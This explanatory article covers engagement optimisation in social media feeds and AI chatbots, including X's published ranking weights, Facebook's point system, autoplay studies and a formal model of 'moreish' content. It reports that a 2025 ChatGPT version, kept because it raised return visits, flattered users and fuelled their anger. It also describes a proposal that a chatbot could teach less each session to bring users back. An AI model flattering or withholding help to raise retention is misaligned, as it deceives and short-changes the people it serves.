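# Engagement optimisation in social media and AI products, and its effects on attention and intimacy

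## What is engagement optimisation, and what is it blamed for?

Engagement optimisation means choosing a product's content, design or behaviour to increase measured use of the product. Social media companies do it when they order a feed by what each user seems most likely to click on, watch or answer. Makers of AI chatbots do it when they choose one version of a chatbot over another because people returned to it more often. Critics blame the practice for fragmented attention among social media users, who switch often between items or tasks and find it harder to stay on one or return to it. They also blame it for artificial intimacy, in which chatbot users feel they have a close relationship with a machine that simulates understanding or affection. Both criticisms rest on the argument that companies earn more when people use their products more. Most of the dispute is about how much of the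 harm this incentive causes.

### Engagement, retention, proxies and tests

Engagement means measured use: clicks, time spent, messages sent, and days on which a user returns. Researchers' definitions differ slightly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report on how platforms choose what to recommend, counts any action a user takes on a recommended item, from a like to the seconds a post stays on screen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* uses the word only for scores based on a user's moment-to-moment actions, which excludes longer-term use. Longer-term use is measured by retention, the share of users still using a product a given number of days after they started.

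Companies measure engagement because the data is readily available. A company may want advertising revenue or contented users, but it can't use either goal directly to choose which post to show someone. It can use engagement, because it can record whether the person reacts to each post. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay therefore describes engagement as a proxy, a quantity that people measure and pursue because what they actually want is hard to measure. A proxy works well as long as it rises and falls with the real goal.

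The usual tool for raising a proxy is the A/B test, an experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Suppose the maker of a photo app tests an evening notification that names a friend who has just posted. The company sends it to 100,000 randomly chosen new users and withholds it from another 100,000. Thirty days later, 22,000 people in the first group still use the app, against 21,000 in the second. Because the groups were random, the notification very probably caused the difference, so the company keeps it. But the company hasn't asked whether the extra thousand were glad of the reminder. Some may have been, while others may have picked up the phone in the middle of dinner and stayed for twenty minutes.

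Something similar happened at OpenAI in spring 2025. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about a new version, and that the company overruled the team after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI released the version on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI conceded that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

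### From scarce attention to an "attachment economy"

The idea that attention is scarce is older than the web. The economist Herbert Simon set it out in a 1971 essay, which *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Just as a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, he wrote, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. Simon concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, and he urged friends to include the hours they spent reading the New York Times when working out what it cost them. His main concern was the design of organisations, where he thought a new computer would relieve managers only if it absorbed more information than it put out. In the extracts he is fairly relaxed about individuals, who he thought were protected from the worst of it by common sense,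 such as his father's rule never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman.

Simon's argument covers the scarcity of attention but not the businesses that profit from using it up by selling advertising. Newspapers and broadcasters sold their audiences' attention for generations before social media existed, and online companies now do the same with much finer measurements. They tune feeds to session length, engagement and return visits because, in the words of another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, these "represent the user attention they can sell to advertisers". When YouTube explained its priorities in 2012, it compared itself with television. It said that its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, but that the average household still watched several hours of television a day, which left a lot of room to grow.

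Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit campaign group. He told a conference in 2018 that every app has "1,000 engineers behind it trying to keep you using it", as Nusca reported in *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products* (2018). At the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* hearing in June 2019, Harris argued that advertising ties profit to captured attention, so companies compete in a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", each appealing to a more basic impulse than its rivals.

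In his written testimony, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Harris described this race as a sequence. Designers began with pull-to-refresh, which he compared to a slot machine, and infinite scroll, which removes the cue to stop. They then added follower counts and likes, which led users to seek attention from one another. After that, companies competed on algorithms that predict which video or post will hold each person longest. Harris called the combined result "human downgrading", a broad term covering loneliness, political polarisation and shorter attention spans. To explain the effect on attention, he proposed that once the easy supply runs out, companies "frack" for more by splitting attention into several streams, so that people do three or four things at once.

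Harris added that average focus and productivity then drop, but he cited no measurement in that passage. Elsewhere he relied on coincidences of timing, such as a 170% rise in high depressive symptoms among teenage girls between 2010 and 2017. That rise is consistent with his account, but also with any other cause that grew over the same years. Google's witness at the hearing, user-experience director Maggie Stanphill, described the company's work on what it calls digital wellbeing (Stanphill, 2019, *Testimony of Maggie Stanphill*).

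The Center for Humane Technology has since extended the argument to chatbots. In its podcast episode *Echo Chambers of One*, its executive director, Daniel Barcay, said that the incentive to raise engagement remained but that the race was now for "our affection and even our intimacy". *Welcome to the Attachment Economy*, a newsletter the Center published in January 2026, called this the "attachment economy" and credited the argument to the researcher Zak Stein. Stein uses "attachment" to mean the system that bonds infants to their caregivers and provides the template for later relationships. According to the Center's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, he argues that capturing attention resembles substance abuse, while capturing attachment resembles a bad relationship, which people have to grieve for when they leave. He expects the most widespread damage to come from "subclinical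 attachment disorders", in which people with no diagnosable illness come to prefer machines to friends or parents.

Stein's evidence does not fully support that claim. He has analysed dozens of cases and read the chat transcripts. Cases that came to notice because something went wrong can establish that a harm occurs, but not how common it is. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the alarm over "AI psychosis" as a "moral panic". On the Center's own podcast, Pattie Maes of MIT said that OpenAI's study of real conversations had found that only a very small percentage of people talked to ChatGPT as if to a lover or closest friend. But ChatGPT is a general assistant, so that finding may not apply to companion chatbots, which people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant.

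Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has written about people and computers since the 1980s, used the phrase "artificial intimacy" in an August 2018 New York Times essay, *There Will Never Be an Age of Artificial Intimacy*, calling it "yet another form of A.I." (Turkle, 2018). This is an early use of the phrase, though not necessarily the first. *Artificial Intimacy* (Brooks, 2021), a book by the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, looked at technologies that learn and exploit human social needs. Turkle's own book of that name came out in September 2026.

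In 2018, Turkle objected that machines perform empathy without having lived a human life, and that children who grow attached to them may lose the capacity for empathy themselves. This objection does not depend on advertising or retention, and would apply equally to a companion robot given away by a charity. By 2026, in *Artificial Intimacy*, Turkle was pairing social media with AI much as the Center does, describing the first as a threat to attention and the second as a threat to "our capacity for attachment". But an objection to the machines themselves calls for different evidence and remedies than an objection to how companies profit from them.

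### Clicks, time and satisfaction

Engagement can be measured in several ways, though much of the criticism treats it as one thing that companies maximise. YouTube alone has optimised for three different measures. Until 2012 its suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks, and the company admitted that this rewarded suggestive thumbnails. Each click counted as a success, even if the video wasn't what the viewer wanted. YouTube later gave the example of a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match who clicks on one video after another and finds only fans in their bedrooms talking about it.

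In 2012 YouTube began optimising its recommendations for watch time, including time spent on later videos. Views immediately fell by 20%, while total viewing time rose. In its announcement, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It was less sure in a later account, written by a man who had worked on the recommendation system for over a decade. He admitted staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube now also asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". It uses a model to predict the ratings of everyone who did not answer.

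Time spent can also rise without return visits rising, and vice versa. TikTok optimises for both, according to Moehring and colleagues. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, but did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a form of engagement too, so this rules out less than it may seem to. They could also be a misleading sign of usefulness. The post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, on the forum LessWrong, describes how a chatbot that taught its user a little less in each session might bring the user back more often.

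Stated satisfaction, or what people report when asked, can diverge from both. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note, quoted by Moehring and colleagues, that Facebook users engage more with posts the closer they come to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based ranking picked for them. YouTube, by contrast, has seen no evidence that such borderline material is more engaging on average, and when it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. A high rating also doesn't show that a video did anyone good. As YouTube points out, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

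### The accusation as a causal chain

Put together, the critics' case has five links. Any one of them can fail while the others hold.

| Link | What critics claim | What evidence would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Revenue | The company earns more when people use the product more | Accounts or experiments relating income to use, after allowing for other causes |
| 2. Metric | The company therefore tracks a measure of use | Internal dashboards, team targets, rules for bonuses |
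| 3. Optimisation | Staff or algorithms make choices because these raise the measure | Records of decisions; ranking formulas; A/B tests in which the measure decided the outcome |
| 4. Product | The product comes out different from what it would have been | Comparison with a version built for another target |
| 5. User | That difference changes people's attention or relationships | Randomised trials that measure attention or relationships directly, over months |

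In a 2012 announcement, YouTube linked watch time to creators' revenue and said it had adopted watch time as its measure and rebuilt its suggestions around it. It reported that viewers were clicking less and watching more. The announcement includes nothing about whether viewers found it harder to concentrate afterwards.

Revenue depends most clearly on use when advertisers pay. The link is looser for a chatbot on a flat subscription, where every extra conversation adds to the company's computing bill. The numbers a company uses to judge its own staff are better evidence of what it optimises for than its public statements, and Moehring and colleagues want platforms to publish those numbers. The strength of the optimisation also varies widely. A feed's ranking model, the software that predicts how a user will react to each post, learns from everything on the screen. An A/B test between two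 versions of a chatbot returns a single bit of information, keep or reject, so the LessWrong post doubts that such tests had done much to shape chatbots by the time of writing. The post adds that this might be changing, since OpenAI had bought the testing company Statsig.

To show that optimisation changed the product, a critic has to say what the alternative would have been. Many people have in mind a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Moehring and colleagues note that such a feed favours whoever posts most often, including spammers, so it is not a neutral baseline.

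The product's effect on its users is the hardest part to test. Lonely people may seek out chatbots, and restless people may seek out feeds, so a correlation between use and harm doesn't show which causes the other. Short experiments will miss effects that build up slowly. Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least twelve months and publish how they compare with everyone else. Even this comparison would show little about attention or intimacy unless someone measured them, because companies ordinarily record only use.

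Without such trials, people rely on testimony, and its timing can mislead. In March 2025, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the Times investigation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began to receive emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails started a month before OpenAI released the flattering version, in late April, that it had kept because users came back to it, so that version cannot explain the first emails. Earlier changes to the model might explain them, or the users' own circumstances, or the experience of talking to a fluent machine that always answers.

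## How does a social media feed learn to hold attention?

A feed's ranking model learns from users' past behaviour to make predictions. The feed combines these predictions with priorities set by the company's staff, who decide how much a like should count relative to a reply or a complaint. The best-documented case is X, formerly Twitter. It is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

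### How X assembles a feed

When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the company's servers usually build them a new list of posts. The steps below are based on the description X (2026) published with its code in May, and on *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August version.

1. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows. To find others, the system represents the user and each post as a list of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
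2. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
3. The ranking model uses the person's history to estimate the probability of each possible reaction to each remaining post.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. It adjusts the totals, sorts the posts and keeps the top 50. After further safety checks, 35 reach the feed.
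6. The app logs what the user does with them.
7. The log becomes part of the user's history, which shapes the next feed, and supplies new examples for retraining the model.

The model learns by comparing its predictions with what users do, so they don't have to tell X what they like. Suppose it predicted a 4% chance that a user would reply to a post. If she replies, training raises the chance it gives similar posts. If she scrolls past, training lowers that chance slightly.

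But the model gets this feedback only on posts that people see. If it wrongly gives a post a low score, few people see the post, so there is little evidence to correct the mistake. X partly compensates by trying out unfamiliar material. It can lift one little-seen post, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place in the feed.

### The ranking formula

X calculates a post's score for a particular user as follows:

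score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

The sum covers every reaction the model predicts. X's May description lists 15, from liking a post to reporting it. By August the model was predicting about sixty quantities, including how many seconds the user would look at the post.

Suppose a user follows two people. One posts a photo of a bridge at dawn, and the other a complaint about a new bus lane. The weights below are from X's August 2026 publication, but the probabilities are hypothetical. The example leaves out most reactions to keep the sum short.

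| Reaction | Weight | Photo: probability | Photo: contribution | Complaint: probability | Complaint: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 6% | 0.030 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Score | | | 0.107 | | 0.144 |

The complaint ranks higher, although the user is over three times as likely to like the photo and twice as likely to dismiss the complaint. If X cut the reply weight from 5 to 2, the photo would rank first without any change in the user, scoring 0.077 to the complaint's 0.024. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of about 3.8.

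X made a change of this kind in July 2026, when it began favouring posts from "mutuals", people who follow each other (Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the boost raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for a mutual's original posts. If the photographer in the example followed the user back, the photo would score 0.257 and easily beat the complaint. The boost adds almost nothing to a mutual's post that the user is unlikely to reply to.

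X then adjusts the totals. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its total, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step separates posts that resemble one another. These rules give up some predicted reactions for variety, but X may want variety only because a monotonous feed might drive people away.

### What X's weights reveal

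X left the weights out of its January 2026 release, and researchers told Engadget that the code was of little use for understanding how the platform worked. The August release included the weights and made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists the main weights. A like counts for 0.5, a repost for 1, and following the author for 4. Replies, quotes and private shares each count for 5, and copying the post's link counts for 20. The negative weights are much larger: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

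X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will react to a post, not the number of reactions it has received. A report subtracts far more per unit of probability than a like adds, with a weight of 234 against 0.5, but reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts only 0.012. Some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

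According to comments in the code, the weights also allow for how common each action is, and a rare action needs a large weight to have any effect. The same confusion led Social Media Today to exaggerate the importance of copied links when it took their weight of 20 as a sign that the algorithm is primarily focused on driving shares.

Viewing time, by contrast, can matter more than its small weight implies. Each predicted second has a weight of 0.004, compared with 0.5 for a like, but if the formula takes the prediction in plain seconds, a little over six seconds of expected viewing counts for as much as a 5% chance of a like. Viewing time may soon matter more. In October 2026 X's owner, Elon Musk, said that the company was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read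 Time* (2026).

X keeps changing the weights that its feed uses to order posts. Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the latest release, from early December 2026, gives a like a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the "not interested" penalty has fallen from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times, even though the penalty itself has grown at every step Mick lists since August.

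The December code also checks for labels that X puts on posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for the replies the model predicts. The rule addresses a common weakness of proxies. Once replies earn an author a larger audience, some authors will write whatever gets replies. Mick could not confirm that the rule was in force, because one switch is missing from the public code. Outsiders also cannot check that X's servers run exactly the code it publishes.

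In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like, according to Messing's analysis on the website of New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. In August 2026, a reply had ten times the weight. Twitter also revised its weights soon after the 2023 release, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

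Facebook made a better-known change to its weights in January 2018, when it introduced a measure called "meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg said it would help the company prioritise personal connections, according to Gizmodo. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* uses leaked documents to reconstruct the point system, in which a like earned one point, a reshare five, and a written comment between 15 and 30. Emoji reactions, such as the heart and the angry face, counted five times as much as a like. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that Facebook treated them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

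Facebook staff built the first version of the measure in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 quoted by CNN Business. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had drawn on a significant amount of research and tested several versions before launch. She also denied that the measure was a "sea change", saying Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares in its ranking.

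Later in 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled to reach readers. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reported the email, pointed out that BuzzFeed's business depended on going viral, so Peretti had a stake in the matter. But Facebook's scoring supports his complaint. At the January 2018 values, 16,000 full-length comments would earn at least 240,000 points, as much as 240,000 likes, even if the commenters were angry.

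Facebook later retreated from part of this scheme. By September 2020 it had reduced emoji reactions to between zero and two points each.

### Infinite scroll, autoplay and the slot machine

Ranking determines which posts people see first, but other features affect how easily they keep going and how often they come back. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the end. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Notifications prompt people to reopen the app, and like counts give them a reason to check on what they have posted. Critics often add unpredictable rewards to the list, because users never know whether they will enjoy the next post.

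Autoplay has the most direct evidence. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) found that turning autoplay off reduced both daily viewing and session length among 76 Netflix users in the United States. Netflix shows long programmes to paying subscribers, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a feed of short clips.

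Independent researchers have also tested notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to different notification schedules for two weeks. Those who received no notifications became more anxious and more worried about missing out, which suggests they still wanted to know what was on their phones.

Instagram began hiding like counts from some users in 2019. Two years later it let everyone choose whether to see them, saying that hiding them had helped some people and annoyed others.

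The argument that infinite scroll holds attention relies more on analogy. Harris has compared the design to a soup bowl that secretly refills from below, citing an experiment in which people with such bowls ate 73% more soup. That experiment would be weak evidence about phone use even if it were flawless, and Cornell University later found that its lead author, Brian Wansink, had committed academic misconduct in his research.

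The slot-machine comparison has a stronger scientific background, but it fits ranked feeds imperfectly. Laboratory animals that receive food after an unpredictable number of lever presses will press quickly and persistently, and slot machines pay out on a similar schedule. A ranked feed puts the posts with the best predicted reactions near the top instead of placing them at random, which should make good posts more predictable. Pulling to refresh also doesn't always produce an independent draw, since on X a second pull within three minutes can use the same pool of posts that the system has already scored.

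Lindström and colleagues tested a related idea in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021). They analysed over a million posts by more than 4,000 people and found that people posted again sooner when likes had been arriving at a higher rate. This timing fitted a model in which likes act as rewards, and an experiment with 176 volunteers confirmed that likes affected behaviour. These results are good evidence that likes encourage posting, but they don't show whether unpredictability keeps people scrolling. Testing that would require comparing two feeds of equal average quality, one more erratic than the other.

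### What happens without ranking

The largest public test of ranking ran for three months during the 2020 US election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which randomly moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

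The chronological feed reduced time spent on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth. On Facebook, participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time per day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. On Instagram the figures were 107% and 84%. The volunteers were therefore unusually heavy users, and the effect on casual users may be different.

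This is strong evidence that ranking keeps people on a platform for longer. It probably doesn't capture the full effect of engagement optimisation, since both groups still had infinite scroll, notifications and like counts. It also doesn't prove that ranking holds people against their wishes. The chronological feeds contained more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, so some people may have left because the feed had got worse. A study of X reported by 404 Media (2026) suggests that users often don't value what ranks highly. Guess and colleagues measured time spent on the platforms and political attitudes, but not the ability to concentrate.

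A newer experiment, published in Nature in February 2026, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 X users to a chronological or a "For You" feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement. It also made users' political opinions more conservative, and this shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed, according to Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026). One reason is that users had followed accounts the algorithm showed them, and those accounts kept appearing in the chronological feed, so switching the algorithm off did not remove the effects of its earlier choices.

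### Feeds of AI-generated video

An ordinary feed can only choose among existing posts, but in September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed for which AI also made the videos. Meta's Vibes appeared inside its Meta AI app, while OpenAI's Sora was a standalone social app. Sora was an attempt to capture the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). But at launch OpenAI said it was not optimising the feed for time spent and had designed the app to encourage people to make videos rather than just watch them.

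On Sora, people wrote the prompts, the model produced the videos, and the feed ranked them much as any other feed would. A system that instead generated videos for each user could in principle make the ranking formula far more powerful. If no existing video scored highly for a particular user, the system could make one that did, try several variations and learn from the response.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora. Access through the app and website was to end on 26 April and developers' access on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the app was using a lot of computing power when OpenAI wanted its chips and staff for business products. TikTok's users supply most of its videos at their own expense, whereas OpenAI had to pay for the computation behind every clip. High costs may not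 have been Sora's only problem, since its popularity had also been brief.

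## Can a company learn what users want by watching what they do?

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses the example of a party host to explain how a company can fail its users while trying to please them. The host notices that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and will now eat most of the second one too. The host means well, but goes only by how quickly the chips disappear.

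Economists call the host's reasoning revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. A feed's ranking formula relies on it whenever a predicted click or reply raises a post's score. Critics such as Harris mostly blame the profit motive for what goes wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a company that wants only to make its users better off, and it still goes wrong because it can record how long people stay but not how much they benefit. A charity offering a browser plug-in to reorder people's feeds would have the same problem if it had only the same records.

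### Two systems and four quantities

The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post or video on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead. At the party, system 2 has in mind how many chips to eat, while system 1 eats the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

The user goes through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to system 1, the user carries on to the next without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account that system 1 may keep the user there too long.

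Four quantities determine what happens:

- Value (v) is the average benefit that system 2 gets from an item while it is still interested.
- Span (q) is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested in more.
- Moreishness (p) is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, so that the user carries on automatically. "Moreish" is a British word for food that is hard to stop eating.
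- The outside option (W) is the benefit the user would get by spending the same time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. If the span is 0.8, there is a one-in-five chance of losing interest after each item, so this phase lasts five items on average. In general it lasts 1/(1 − q) items, and each one leaves the user better off by v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to system 1. This phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs the user W, the benefit of whatever they would otherwise have done. Adding the two phases together gives:

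average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Welfare here means how much more system 2 gains from a visit than from spending the time elsewhere. If welfare would be negative, the user doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

Increases in moreishness and span both lengthen sessions. Higher moreishness reduces users' welfare, while greater span increases it as long as the items are worth more than the alternative. A company that sees only longer sessions can't tell which of the two has risen.

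### A worked example

Suppose an app shows cooking videos. A typical user gets 2 units of value from each video while the interest lasts, and could get 1 by spending the same few minutes on something else. The company tests several changes. The numbers below are hypothetical, with the last two columns calculated from the others using the formulas.

| Version | Value | Span | Moreishness | Average session | Welfare |
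|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| Wider range of dishes | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 videos | 10 |
| Recipes padded out over several videos | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 videos | 3 |
| Some cliffhanger endings | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 videos | 4 |
| Many cliffhanger endings | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 videos | 1 |
| Slightly more cliffhangers still | 2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 videos | 0 |

If the company tests each version against the original and judges them by session length, it will approve every change except the last. Only the wider range of dishes makes users better off, but the company would have no reason to prefer it to the padded recipes, since both double session length.

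Users keep watching the padded recipe videos because each one is still worth slightly more to them than the alternative, not because System 1 overrides their self-control. The harm is that they take longer to get what they came for. A chatbot might similarly teach its user a little less in each session.

As the company adds more cliffhangers, sessions grow from five videos to nine, and then the user abruptly stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a platform heavily and then announce that they are deleting their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness changes, sessions are longest at the level where the user gains nothing from visiting. In this example, that level is about 0.83, and the average session is ten videos long.

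Moreishness isn't always bad, because things that hook people often please them too. Suppose each cliffhanger also made the videos more enjoyable, so their value rose from 2 towards 3 as moreishness rose from 0 towards 1. Welfare would then climb from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when sessions were a little over six videos long. But a company maximising session length would keep adding cliffhangers until sessions reached about 14.5 videos and welfare had fallen to zero. Session length would be a good guide to welfare only at first, because it would keep rising after welfare began to fall.

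Kleinberg and colleagues also find that maximising engagement is close to the best a company could do for its users if no item is very moreish and all items have roughly equal value. A host can safely keep refilling the salad bowl, for example. In practice, a company choosing among millions of posts doesn't know which ones are moreish.

### How a company could tell the difference

One way a well-meaning company can find out what users want is to count the people who stay away. When the company in the cooking app example added many cliffhangers, the typical user watched nine videos at a time, but a user whose outside option was worth 1.2 instead of 1 would already have left. Longer sessions among fewer visitors are therefore a warning sign, which a company will miss if it looks only at the people who visit.

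This gives companies some reason to track retention as well as time spent. In the model, though, return visits are informative because system 2 decides whether to open the app, and a notification can prompt someone to open it with little thought. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar point about videos embedded in other sites, which reach people who never chose to visit the platform.

Design changes can also help a company distinguish moreishness from span. If people often leave as soon as the app suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. The company could also ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

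The model contains no data about real users, and some of its assumptions favour the company. Its users correctly predict how much they will gain from a visit, so optimisation can take away everything they gain but can't, on average, leave them worse off than if the app didn't exist. People who underestimate how long they will stay can end up worse off. The model also leaves out habits, although a person who scrolls every night for a month may find it harder to stop.

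A further, debatable assumption is that system 2's preferences are the person's real preferences. Someone who planned to spend Sunday afternoon reading a serious novel, but spent it laughing at videos without regretting it, may simply have made a bad plan.

### Goodhart's law and unmeasured work

The model belongs to a longer line of work on the effects of pursuing a proxy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes a worse guide once people try to raise it. Before the cooking app changed anything, a long session was good evidence that a viewer was interested. Once the company looked for ways to lengthen sessions, it found padding and cliffhangers as well as better videos.

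In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a related result about employees who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to work on the others, a stronger reward for the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The employer may then do better to pay a flat wage. For example, teachers who are paid according to test scores may teach less of what the test leaves out.

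Holmström and Milgrom's result could apply to a product team whose bonuses depend on watch time, or to a company whose advertising revenue does. The result assumes that people respond to rewards, but the party host misreads the guests despite gaining nothing from serving more chips. A company could therefore stop rewarding its staff for watch time and still misread its users.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

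These results show that engagement can mislead, but not how often it does. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed.

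Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and scored the answers 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no.

Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the ranking 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones, which is a very small difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary.) But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets. The political tweets chosen by the ranking also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations.

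Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. If time spent were a good measure of what people wanted, they should have strongly preferred the ranked tweets. They preferred them only slightly overall, which suggests that Twitter could learn something about people's wishes from their behaviour, but not much more than it could already learn from whom they chose to follow.

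The study has important limits. It compared single snapshots of each feed, and people may judge tweets differently when rating twenty of them in a survey than when scrolling as usual. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey).

That political imbalance may matter, according to a newer study of X. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' personal values with the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. The users stated their own values, and a language model labelled posts using a standard list of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and societal security. The researchers calculated how closely the two rankings of values matched, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

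Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But in choosing among those posts, X's "For You" ranking tended to favour values that people ranked lower, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

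Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well in both parties. Replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies slightly contradicted their stated values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people often reply to posts to argue with them, and that the ranking then shows them more posts to argue with. Treating such replies as a sign of interest would be a serious mistake on X, which gives replies far more weight than likes.

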